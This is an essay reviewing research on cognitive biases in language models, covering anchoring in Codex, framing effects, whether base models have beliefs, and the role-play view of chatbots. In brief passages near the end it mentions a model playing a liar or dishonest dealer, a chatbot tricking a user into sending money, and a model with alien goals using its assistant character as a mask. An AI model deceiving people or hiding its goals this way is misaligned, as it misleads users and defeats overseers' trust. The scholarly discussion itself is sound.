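*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) looked for something similar in two models that write code, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. Jones and Steinhardt used a standard set of 164 programming problems, each with a description of what the program should do and a few examples of correct results. In one problem, the model has to write a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, in order. Above the problem, they placed another function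 with the same name. It began with the first few lines of a correct solution and ended with wrong lines that went through the two lists and printed them. The model then had to complete the real function.

The wrong function consistently lowered both models' accuracy. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex used the misleading loop in 32% to 61% of its answers and the print command in 26% to 44%. It often did more than copy the wrong function. In the example with two lists, it kept the loop but replaced the print command with a step from the correct solution. Between 3% and 11% of all its answers used the loop and were still correct.

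Thorstad replies that an anchor's influence is a bias only if it exceeds what the anchor justifies as evidence. House buyers offer more when the asking price is higher, which is sensible because asking prices carry information about value. The functions in this experiment were informative too, since they contained part of the right answer. Codex and CodeGen had also learned mostly from code by people who weren't trying to mislead anyone. If a colleague asks you to finish a program and has left a half-written attempt above it, you would normally take the attempt as a guide to what they want, which might include printing the lists.

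Thorstad says that Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models gave the misleading function too much weight, and that they don't try to. But their results provide some evidence that the models did. The prompt also contained a plain description of the task and examples of correct results, which are much better evidence of what the programmer wants than an attempt that doesn't fit them. Jones and Steinhardt also tried giving the misleading function a different name from the function the model had to complete. A shared name is a good reason to think that one function is a draft of the other, so a reader who was weighing relevance should have paid less attention to the misleading function once the names differed, but the change made almost no difference to the models' answers.

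In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt made the extra function irrelevant to the task. They took the opening of a random problem from the set and gave it a one-line body that did no useful work. When that line was only a notice that the function hadn't been written yet, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and it repeated the line in 91.7% of its answers. Repeating the line may be a reasonable guess about what comes next in the file, because a programmer who leaves one function unwritten has often left the next one unwritten too. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that such patterns in public code might explain some of their results. But the guess doesn't help the programmer, who asked for a working function.

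The results of a smaller experiment with GPT-3 are harder to defend as reasonable inferences. Jones and Steinhardt gave it statements such as "The length of the Mississippi river (in miles) is greater than 1000" and then asked for the length. Someone who says this has probably picked a number not far below the true one, so it could be sensible to lower a high estimate towards 1,000. Yet GPT-3's revised estimate exactly matched the number in the statement 67% of the time. Treating that number as useful information can't justify these answers, because an answer of 1,000 contradicts the statement. The experiment had only 14 questions, and about 41% of the outputs were gibberish, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

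### Thorstad's concession on framing

Thorstad doesn't think every alleged bias can be defended. The 2023 forerunner of his paper was subtitled *Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism*, after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. In that version, as summarised in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024), he accepts that there is good evidence of framing effects in language models and that they are undesirable.

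A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when only the description of the options changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a disease is likely to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first. But most prefer the second when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths. In that description, 400 people die under the first programme, and the second has a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

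Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave both descriptions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. In the first test, each model chose one programme when the outcomes were given as lives saved and the other when they were given as deaths. When they tested Bard again about six months later, its choices were consistent.

The defences from the other cases don't apply to the disease problem. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so no belief about how common things are could justify different choices. A speaker's wording can hint at a recommendation, as when a doctor stresses how many patients survive an operation. But each version of the disease problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so the wording doesn't obviously favour either. A defender might still say that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least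 200", and "400 people will die" can mean "at least 400", which would make the safe programme look better in the first version and worse in the second. Researchers could test this by adding "exactly" to the numbers. If the effect disappeared, the models would probably have been drawing a reasonable inference from a vague sentence.

Talboy and Fuller's experiment is weaker evidence than the concession suggests. *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024) points out that they tested each bias with one-off questions. Their prompt also told the models to imagine being a human without reference materials and said that guesses were acceptable, so a model that gave the usual human answer may just have been following the prompt.

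Other results support the concession better. Jones and Steinhardt found that, with the probabilities from the original problem, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often when the question was phrased in terms of people not being saved. When the gamble had better odds, GPT-3 chose it under both phrasings. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that wording also affects models' choices between a reward now and a larger one later. One of these effects arises when the question states that taking one reward means getting nothing at the other time, which was already implied. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases, including framing, and collected over 2.8 million responses. Every model showed some bias, with average rates between 17.8% and 57.3%, although these averages don't separate framing from biases that might be easier to defend.

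### Telling a reasonable inference from an excuse

Kahneman complained that defenders of human rationality recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". The complaint is fair if a defender may choose a model's supposed beliefs and goals after seeing its answer, because that would excuse as much as choosing its environment afterwards. Oaksford and Chater's account avoids this problem by specifying what information people use and how much each card is worth. It could therefore have been wrong about people, and it does seem to be wrong about Chinchilla.

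If an alleged bias is a reasonable inference, it should also change when the information changes. If a model calls sentences negative because most of its training examples were, a model trained on a dataset with more interactions should do so less often. If a model copies from an earlier function because that function is relevant, it should stop copying when the function is made irrelevant. Codex failed a test of this kind when it repeated a useless line from an unrelated problem.

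An inference can be reasonable and still not answer the question that was asked. Dasgupta and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether arguments were valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. It usually called an argument valid if the conclusion was believable and invalid if it wasn't, and the argument's actual validity had only a small effect. People make similar errors, and accept arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Thorstad notes that this is to be expected on a probabilistic view of reasoning, since a good argument should make its conclusion probable, and a conclusion that was likely to begin with will usually end up likely. That would be a good reply if the question were whether to believe the conclusion, but Chinchilla was asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A mathematician who checked proofs by asking whether the theorem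 was likely to be true would accept bad proofs of true theorems.

Thorstad finds further support in the fact that people and models give the same odd answers even though they work very differently inside. He argues that it would be surprising for such different reasoners to make the same mistake, but less surprising for both to find the sensible response to the same problem. This argument would be strong if people and models had learned independently. But language models learn from what people write and may have picked up human mistakes, so their agreement with people doesn't show that the shared answers are correct.

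## The view that a pure text predictor is neither rational nor irrational

Thorstad defends some models' answers as good reasoning. A more radical defence is that norms of rationality don't apply to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. On this view, a base model that rates Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Hofweber and colleagues reach this conclusion by asking what a belief is. They limit it to base models and think that assistants may be different. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by attributing the error to a character whose words the model is writing.

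### What a belief is supposed to achieve

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to conclude that language models have beliefs because they answer questions correctly. Many models can name the capital of France, so they seem to know that it is Paris, and almost all philosophers accept that knowing something involves believing it. But a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow doesn't know anything about animals. A model might likewise store information that people can use without believing any of it.

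Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that something inside a language model represents the world, which some critics doubt. They argue that representing a situation isn't enough for believing in it. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, even though what they represent is false. Believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief gave them more confidence in the kitchen, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

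The rest of the argument applies this to a network trained on text:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a trained network comes from what the network is supposed to do.
3. A base model is supposed to give each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the training text.
4. A state inside a base model is therefore correct if it helps to match the text, whether or not it is true.
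5. So a base model has no beliefs, and norms about how beliefs should fit together don't apply to it.

One reply is that a network can hardly predict text about the world without building some model of the world. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, and also that a true world model will usually predict better than a false one. But a false model might be simpler and predict some bodies of text better. Suppose a network has to predict essays by schoolchildren who think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. A network whose world model included the same mistake might predict the essays very well, and by the standard of the training task nothing would be wrong with it.

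### The argument from incoherent text

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that demanding coherence from a base model would go against what it is meant to learn. The text it learns from contradicts itself. One page claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and another denies it. They argue that a model that captures this text properly should therefore end up incoherent. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. Two witnesses may disagree about the colour of a car, but a detective who listens to them is trying to find out what colour it was.

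This argument depends on the previous one. We expect people to be coherent even though they learn a great deal from other people's contradictory reports. A base model must differ in its aim, since a person uses the reports to find out about the world, while the model learns to reproduce them. If training doesn't settle what a model's internal states are for, then contradictory training text doesn't excuse the model from coherence any more than contradictory newspapers excuse their reader.

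A base model also probably doesn't need contradictory internal states to affirm a claim in one document and deny it in another. A historian of a disputed election can describe both sides' claims accurately without believing both. A network could similarly represent that people on health forums usually say one thing about knuckle cracking and that doctors usually say another, and use whichever fits the document. This network would predict text better than one that mixed the two claims without regard to who was writing.

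### How a model could come to aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues describe three changes that could turn a model's states into beliefs. The first is post-training. If human raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. The second is perception. A model connected to a camera could have states that respond to its surroundings, much as people's beliefs respond to what they see. The third is for developers to choose training text because it is true. Text that is true by luck isn't enough, because a standard of correctness concerns what a state is supposed to do.

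Coherence norms then follow from the aim. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so at least one of them is defective. For degrees of confidence, Hofweber and colleagues rely on the accuracy argument that incoherent probabilities are always further from the truth than they need to be. They don't extend this to norms about changing one's mind. Bayesians require a thinker to revise probabilities when evidence arrives, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that perceives nothing. When developers edit a fact stored in a model, they make the change, not the model, so it is neither a rational nor an irrational change of mind, though the resulting beliefs should still fit together.

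An assistant tuned for truthfulness is subject to two standards, coherence and accurate imitation of text. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing at the first or succeeding at the second by reproducing contradictory text, and its answers alone don't show which. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, but it's hard to see why, since a pure imitator would show the same pattern.

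### A measure of a model's confidence

To apply the rules of probability to a model's beliefs, one needs a number for how strongly it believes something. The probabilities inside a language model are for tokens, and the chance that "yes" comes next in a document is not the chance that a statement is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two in steps. They begin with the question "Is it the case that p?" and the probability that the model continues with "yes". This number is too low, because a model can agree in other words, such as "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. The total is still too low, because a model can also change the subject or decline to answer. They therefore compare agreement only with disagreement:

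cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p, or its degree of confidence that p is true. Assent is the total probability of replies that agree, and dissent is the total probability of replies that disagree. Suppose a model is asked whether a bridge is open, and it gives a probability of 0.45 to agreeing, 0.15 to disagreeing and 0.40 to replies such as "I can't check that". Its credence that the bridge is open is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

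The formula doesn't guarantee coherent credences. If someone asks whether the bridge is closed, the same model might give 0.30 to agreeing and 0.20 to disagreeing, for a credence of 0.60. The bridge is either open or closed, so this credence and the model's 0.75 credence that it is open should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.35. This could easily happen if people in the training text tend to say yes to whatever they're asked. Anyone who bought a $1 ticket on each statement at those prices would pay $1.35 to collect $1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow for such results, because they regard coherence as a norm that a believer can break, not as part of what a credence is. They expect that a base model trained on incoherent text could have credences above 50% in both a statement and its denial, and they don't think this would violate a norm.

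They leave replies such as "I am certain that p" off the list of ways of agreeing. A model that says it is certain of p ought to have a high credence in p, and researchers couldn't check whether it does if they had used that reply to calculate the credence. The measure also fails for any model that can lie, because it records what the model would say, which may differ from what it believes.

The formula has a further problem with base models. Suppose 75% of the people who answer a question in some context say yes, 25% say no, and all of them are certain. The formula assigns a credence of 0.75 to a base model that matches them, but that number is the share of people who say yes, and none of them is 75% confident. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a base model has no beliefs for the number to measure. But post-training starts from these probabilities, so a credence of 0.75 in an assistant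 may still partly reflect disagreement among the people who wrote its training text.

### Whether training settles what a state is for

The most questionable step in the main argument assumes that states inside a network take their standard of correctness from the whole network's task. By the same reasoning, a human belief would be correct if it helped its owner to have children, since evolution selected brains for that. Yet a monk who has sworn never to have children can still get his sums right or wrong. Astral Codex Ten, which mentions such a monk, adds that children learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If learning by prediction prevented a state from aiming at truth, we would have to doubt that children's beliefs about sums aim at truth.

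One reply is that the parts of a system can have functions of their own. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though evolution kept hearts because animals with good ones had more offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make a similar case for language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, drawing on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a mental state depends on its function, and usually on what natural selection favoured it for. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with those states caught more flies. Training likewise keeps the network settings that lower the loss. If keeping track of physical facts helps a network predict a physics textbook, training selects for doing so. Unlike mutations, changes to a network during training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that matters, because both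 processes involve a goal that a system can fail to reach.

Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Using the model's internal activity, a separate program classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to change what the model represented about the board, its predicted moves changed accordingly. If such a model represents a black piece where there is a white one, it seems natural to say that it is wrong about the board.

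Hofweber and colleagues could answer that the real defect in a wrong board is that it leads to bad predictions. In Othello, the two standards, truth and good prediction, nearly always agree, so the example can't show which one matters. They disagree in the example of the false but useful world model, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because people have false but useful beliefs too. The person who wrongly believes they are a head chef gains confidence from the belief, and Hofweber and colleagues still call it defective. So a false state can be useful and its falsity can still matter. To reach their conclusion, they would have to show that the false state in the network is not also a mistake, which is only an assumption in the example.

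The state that helps the network predict schoolchildren's essays may not be false. It might correctly represent what the children think about the Earth's orbit. One could test this by having the network continue an astronomy textbook. If it relied on the same state there, it would have the astronomy wrong and would predict the textbook badly. If it didn't, the state was probably about the children's beliefs.

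Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. Raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. If most raters think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, post-training favours that answer, along with whatever internal states produce it. One can reply that parents and teachers also correct children according to their own beliefs, yet children's beliefs still aim at truth. But this reply makes it harder to exclude base models. Most people who write encyclopedia articles try to say what is true, so a network that learns from their writing has an indirect connection to the truth, much like the one raters provide.

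Hofweber and colleagues could insist that the purpose of the training makes the difference. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. The trained networks have the same parameters and give the same answers, but on this view only the first could have beliefs. Functions do sometimes depend on history. A stone used as a paperweight has a function it lacked on the beach. But one reason to ask whether a model has beliefs is to predict and explain what it does, and for that purpose the two networks are the same.

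### Beliefs as a matter of interpretation

Some philosophers avoid this result by ignoring how a system came about. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that for interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, a chess program thinks its queen is in danger if supposing that it thinks so is the best way to predict its next move.

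*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses this idea to argue that language models may have beliefs. Its evidence is that models can produce new names that refer to things, which is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by describing their inner workings. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think a system with beliefs and desires should behave stably enough for its words to make sense as steps towards its goals, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of this.

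Interpretationism also limits how irrational a system can be. It holds that a system has beliefs only if its behaviour mostly makes sense, so a system can be irrational occasionally, but one that always broke the rules of rationality would have no beliefs at all. Across thousands of documents, a base model will affirm and deny almost any disputed claim, depending on who seems to be writing, so nobody could predict its output by attributing a single consistent set of beliefs to it. Within one document, though, attributing beliefs to the speaker is often the easiest way to predict what comes next. An interpretationist may therefore count many of the speakers in a base model's output as believers without concluding that the model itself is one.

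In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite position to the interpretationists. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that wrote both "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is not a bank teller" would not have contradicted itself, because neither sentence would mean anything. Their conclusion covers assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as well as base models. It is of little help to users, who read the sentences as ordinary English and must decide which one to act on.

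### Errors that belong to a character

The other version of the view begins with what a base model writes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improv actor. Developers start the conversation with a short script that introduces a helpful assistant and usually includes some sample dialogue. The model then writes the text that best continues the script. The assistant can seem to have beliefs and goals, as a character in a play does, but the model has none of its own. Shanahan and colleagues credit the pseudonymous writer Janus with the idea that the model is a simulator, which can produce endless characters without being any of them.

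On this account, a character can be irrational even though the model is not. A novelist who gives a muddled detective two contradictory theories has not contradicted herself. If a model writes a character who says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, the character commits the conjunction fallacy, and the model has only written the line. The argument doesn't require that base models lack beliefs, because novelists have beliefs and readers still don't blame them for their characters' mistakes.

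The comparison with an actor is imperfect because a model doesn't settle on one role in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object need not choose one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, many possible speakers fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. On this view, when a base model gives the wrong answer to the Linda question 85% of the time, its answers are drawn from many possible speakers rather than from one person who wavers.

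Shanahan and colleagues use role play to distinguish several ways a model can say something false. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France, the 2018 winners, are the current champions. It is then playing a well-informed person from an earlier time, who would say this sincerely. A model can also play a liar, or it can make things up. Generating the reply many times helps to tell these cases apart, because the answers stay much the same if the character is sincere and vary widely if the model is making things up. A liar's answers may also be stable, but a good liar tells different people different things. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it. A user could expose the dealer by playing a buyer who knows the age in one conversation and a buyer who doesn't in another.

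### One question, two speakers

Suppose a base model has to continue two documents that contain the Linda question. In one, the next speaker is a first-year student who has never studied statistics, and in the other, it is a statistics professor explaining the answer to a class. The model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.85 for the student and 0.03 for the professor, and these figures match how often such people give that answer. If we read the figures as credences, the model is both 85% and 3% confident of the same claim. It makes more sense to say that the model has accurately portrayed a student who is usually wrong and a professor who is usually right.

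Suppose a third document doesn't identify the speaker, and the student and the professor are equally likely. The best prediction is the average, a 44% chance of the wrong answer. The speaker's answer is then evidence about who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, a wrong answer raises the probability that the speaker is the student to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.03), or about 97%. The table shows what the model should then predict for a second question of the same kind, if each speaker's error rate stays the same.

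| Answers so far | Chance that the speaker is the student | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 44% |
| One wrong | 97% | 82% |
| One right | 13% | 14% |

A base model can therefore make repeated mistakes in a conversation to keep a character consistent, even if it has no weakness in probability theory. So a run of errors from a single prompt is poor evidence of what the model can do.

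If the error belongs to the character, a different character should not make it. If the professor also picks the feminist bank teller, it is probably because the model can't write a professor who avoids the error. Marks and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better.

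Other mistakes don't suit any ordinary character. Marks and colleagues mention assistants that put 9.11 above 9.9 or miscount the letter R in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply by saying the sum was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. People rarely change their minds like this about simple sums. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was portraying someone who is knowledgeable but also says no to apparent trick questions, and that it failed to combine the two traits. They may be right, but then the failure is the model's rather than the character's. Also, if human-like mistakes count as good portrayal and strange ones as bad portrayal, no mistake could count against this account, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

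### Who answers for the assistant

Most users interact with the default assistant rather than the many speakers a base model can imitate. Marks and colleagues describe this assistant as one character that post-training has selected and refined. Someone who asks it about a medical test, without asking how a first-year student would reply, has no reason to expect a student's answer. If the assistant reasons like the student anyway, the accuracy of the portrayal doesn't justify the answer, because the assistant shouldn't be portraying a student here.

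It is also uncertain how well the distinction between model and character survives post-training. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warned that after further training the distinction "may start to break down". Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, so the character's mistakes aren't the model's. At the other extreme, the model is an agent with alien goals that uses the character as a mask, and the character's mistakes may be part of the model's plan. They think their evidence doesn't settle the question, although a tuned model's apparent preferences can affect even the words it writes for the user.

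Even if every error belongs to a character, people still act on what the character says. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot tricked someone into sending real money, the victim would find it "little consolation" that the chatbot was only playing a role. A patient misled by an honest mistake about a medical test would be no better consoled. A character can't compensate the patient or correct the product, so responsibility has to fall on the people who chose the character and offered it to the public. Similarly, a newspaper that prints medical advice under an invented name is responsible for the advice, and a manufacturer is responsible for a toaster that burns the bread, even though toasters are neither rational nor irrational.

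## Are the models' errors copied from people?

Imitation excuses a model's error only if people make the same error. Yudkowsky's actress can't blame the part if she stumbles over words that the person she plays finds easy. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025) states the usual assumption that models learn people's reasoning errors from human text. A copied error should go in the same direction as people's, occur about as often, and come from human text. The direction is the easiest of these to test, and the source is the hardest.

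### Early results

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave twelve puzzles about logic and probability to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. These models are now old, but the marking method is still useful. The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it resembled one a person might give, which let them separate the usual human mistakes from other wrong answers.

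The seven models gave about 420 wrong answers, and only about 80 of these, or 19%, were mistakes that psychologists had documented in people. GPT-3.5 made these human mistakes most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but about twice as many of its answers were wrong in some other way.

Some of the other errors were odd because the answer contradicted the model's own reasoning. Google's Bard worked out that it had to turn over two letters to check a rule about postage, then answered that it had to turn over one. The smallest Llama 2 made a similar error on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. The model wrote that staying would lose and switching would win, then concluded that it made no difference. Many people also say that it makes no difference,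 but usually because they think the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door. Whether the model's error counts as human therefore depends on whether we compare conclusions or reasons.

Three of the puzzles were rewordings that make the problem easier for people. Most of the models did better only on the one about a medical test, and the Llama models did no better on any of the three.

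Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also treat the variation between a model's runs as a clear difference from people, but this variation seems weaker evidence against copying than the odd errors. People differ from one another, so a model that matched the whole mixture of people in its training text would vary too. A test for copying would have to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers from a group of people.

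Studies of single models had already given mixed results. According to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 gave the usual human answer to the Linda problem. It was also asked whether a small or a large hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys, and it answered, as people tend to, that the two are about equal. The correct answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. But GPT-3 got roughly the right answer to a problem about a taxi accident, in which people tend to ignore how common each colour of taxi is.

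*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT made a human error more often than people did. ChatGPT chose "an artist who likes to read" over "an artist" as the more probable description of a woman in 18 of 20 trials, while 10 of 20 people made the same choice. A low sampling temperature only amplifies an existing majority, so it wouldn't explain the gap by itself if people in general split evenly. Twenty people are too few to tell whether they do.

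### Swapping the instruction data

An error that looks human may come from the examples used in instruction tuning, or from chance events in training, rather than from the text the base model learned to predict. To separate these causes, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different sets of instructions. They tuned each base model on both sets, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

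Each measurement compared a neutral question with a version designed to produce the bias. For anchoring, the model had to choose what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and in the second version it first had to answer whether the share should be more than 74%. A model's bias score was the difference between its average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction the bias predicts.

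Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this partly with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

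The base model therefore mattered more than the instructions, but two models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than two with different bases. Random seeds also changed some scores considerably, so the researchers averaged over three seeds.

The base models' scores are puzzling. The table shows the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues compare each base model with its developers' tuned version. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes. The researchers measured belief bias, Chinchilla's tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion, separately for valid and invalid arguments.

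| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All the base models' scores are close to zero, and only T5's 0.09 differs significantly from it. If biases came mainly from the base model, we would expect these scores to show more bias. Itzhak and colleagues argue that prediction training leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. That may be right, but a base model that doesn't understand the task may also answer both versions of a question more or less at random, which gives a score near zero whatever its other habits. The low scores therefore don't show that the base models were free of bias, but they also provide no evidence that these models were reproducing human error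 at the human rate.

Tracing a bias to the base model also doesn't show that the model copied it from people. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, and Itzhak and colleagues leave open which of these differences matters. Both models learned from text that people wrote, yet after tuning they leaned in opposite directions on two of the three biases in the table. If each had simply copied people, they should have leaned the same way.

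### Picking up a bias from the prompt

Some biases can enter through the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the two had exactly the same value. They also told the models that people treat the currencies differently, for instance preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then asked each model which it would itself prefer, a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, or a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies.

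With 10 units guaranteed, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed the human preference, taking the sure sum in the popular currency but not in the other one. This cost them nothing, because the lottery was also worth 10 units. With only 5 units guaranteed, 17.0% still followed the preference, even though it meant giving up half the value.

In the next experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the 12 Tenits if the currencies were worth the same, so the choice gives no reason to think that people like Tenits better. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's written answers show why, since in every session it inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

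The model seems to have misread what people prefer and then imitated the preference it wrongly attributed to them. Imitation can't excuse the result, because people treat the currencies alike and a perfect imitator would too. But the prompt encourages the mistake. It says that people "tend to treat them differently" and then gives the choices as examples, so a cooperative reader might assume that they illustrate a difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't ask people the same question, and people might have misread it in the same way.

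Their other experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They measured it with a number, λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally and 2 for someone who gives losses double weight. The models read about an invented experiment in which people had either avoided bets on a coin toss or been keen to take them, and then decided whether to accept the same bets. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after it read about cautious people and about 0.93 after it read about keen ones. GPT-4o's λ shifted in the same direction, but less. The size of the invented experiment, 10,583 participants or 43, made little difference, although the smaller group is much weaker evidence of what people are like.

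Real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without a paper to read. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a review that estimated people's average λ at 1.96, and was 1.04 with a review that found hardly any loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih stress that the models became more loss averse even though the research presents loss aversion as a bias. But their prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, and a report of what people choose contains little to base a choice on except those people's choices. The invented experiment is better evidence that models adopt what they read about, because it didn't include that instruction.

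If a document describes cautious people and then lists some decisions about the same bets, those decisions are probably cautious, so a base model would have good reason to predict cautious ones. These experiments, however, asked assistants for their own choices and put the bias into the prompt. They make it plausible that a model could learn human errors from the large psychological literature about them, but they don't show that any bias came from the training text.

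### Biases that run backwards

A model that copied people would at least lean in the human direction. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models from four developers, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He used 30 short workplace scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the benchmark that also supplied most of the biases in the swapping experiment. After 12,350 calls to the models, he calculated a score for each scenario:

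s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the answer shifts in the direction expected of people. If a high anchor moves a model's average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

| Bias | Average score | Compared with the expected human direction |
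|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Same |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Availability | −0.035 | No clear effect |

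Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs, and escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing project because of what one has already put into it. Only the anchoring and framing results were reliable across the five scenarios for each bias. Results varied so much across the loss-aversion scenarios that the interval around their average runs from −0.914 to +0.031.

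A negative framing score means that the wording changes the model's answer in the opposite direction from the one psychologists expect in people. This is just as much of a problem for a user as the human bias, but someone who checked only for that bias would miss it.

Loss aversion may be different. Kraishan points out that someone who simply maximized expected value would produce a reversal of this kind on these scenarios, so some of the "reversed" answers may not be mistakes. He guesses that developers may have trained the models towards answers that look rational.

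No people took part in the study. It took the direction of human bias from the benchmark, whose creators had reported biases in that direction across 20 earlier models. Kraishan can't say whether the contrast comes from his newer models or his different method. Such conflicts aren't unusual. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that models favoured the status quo in one study and change in another.

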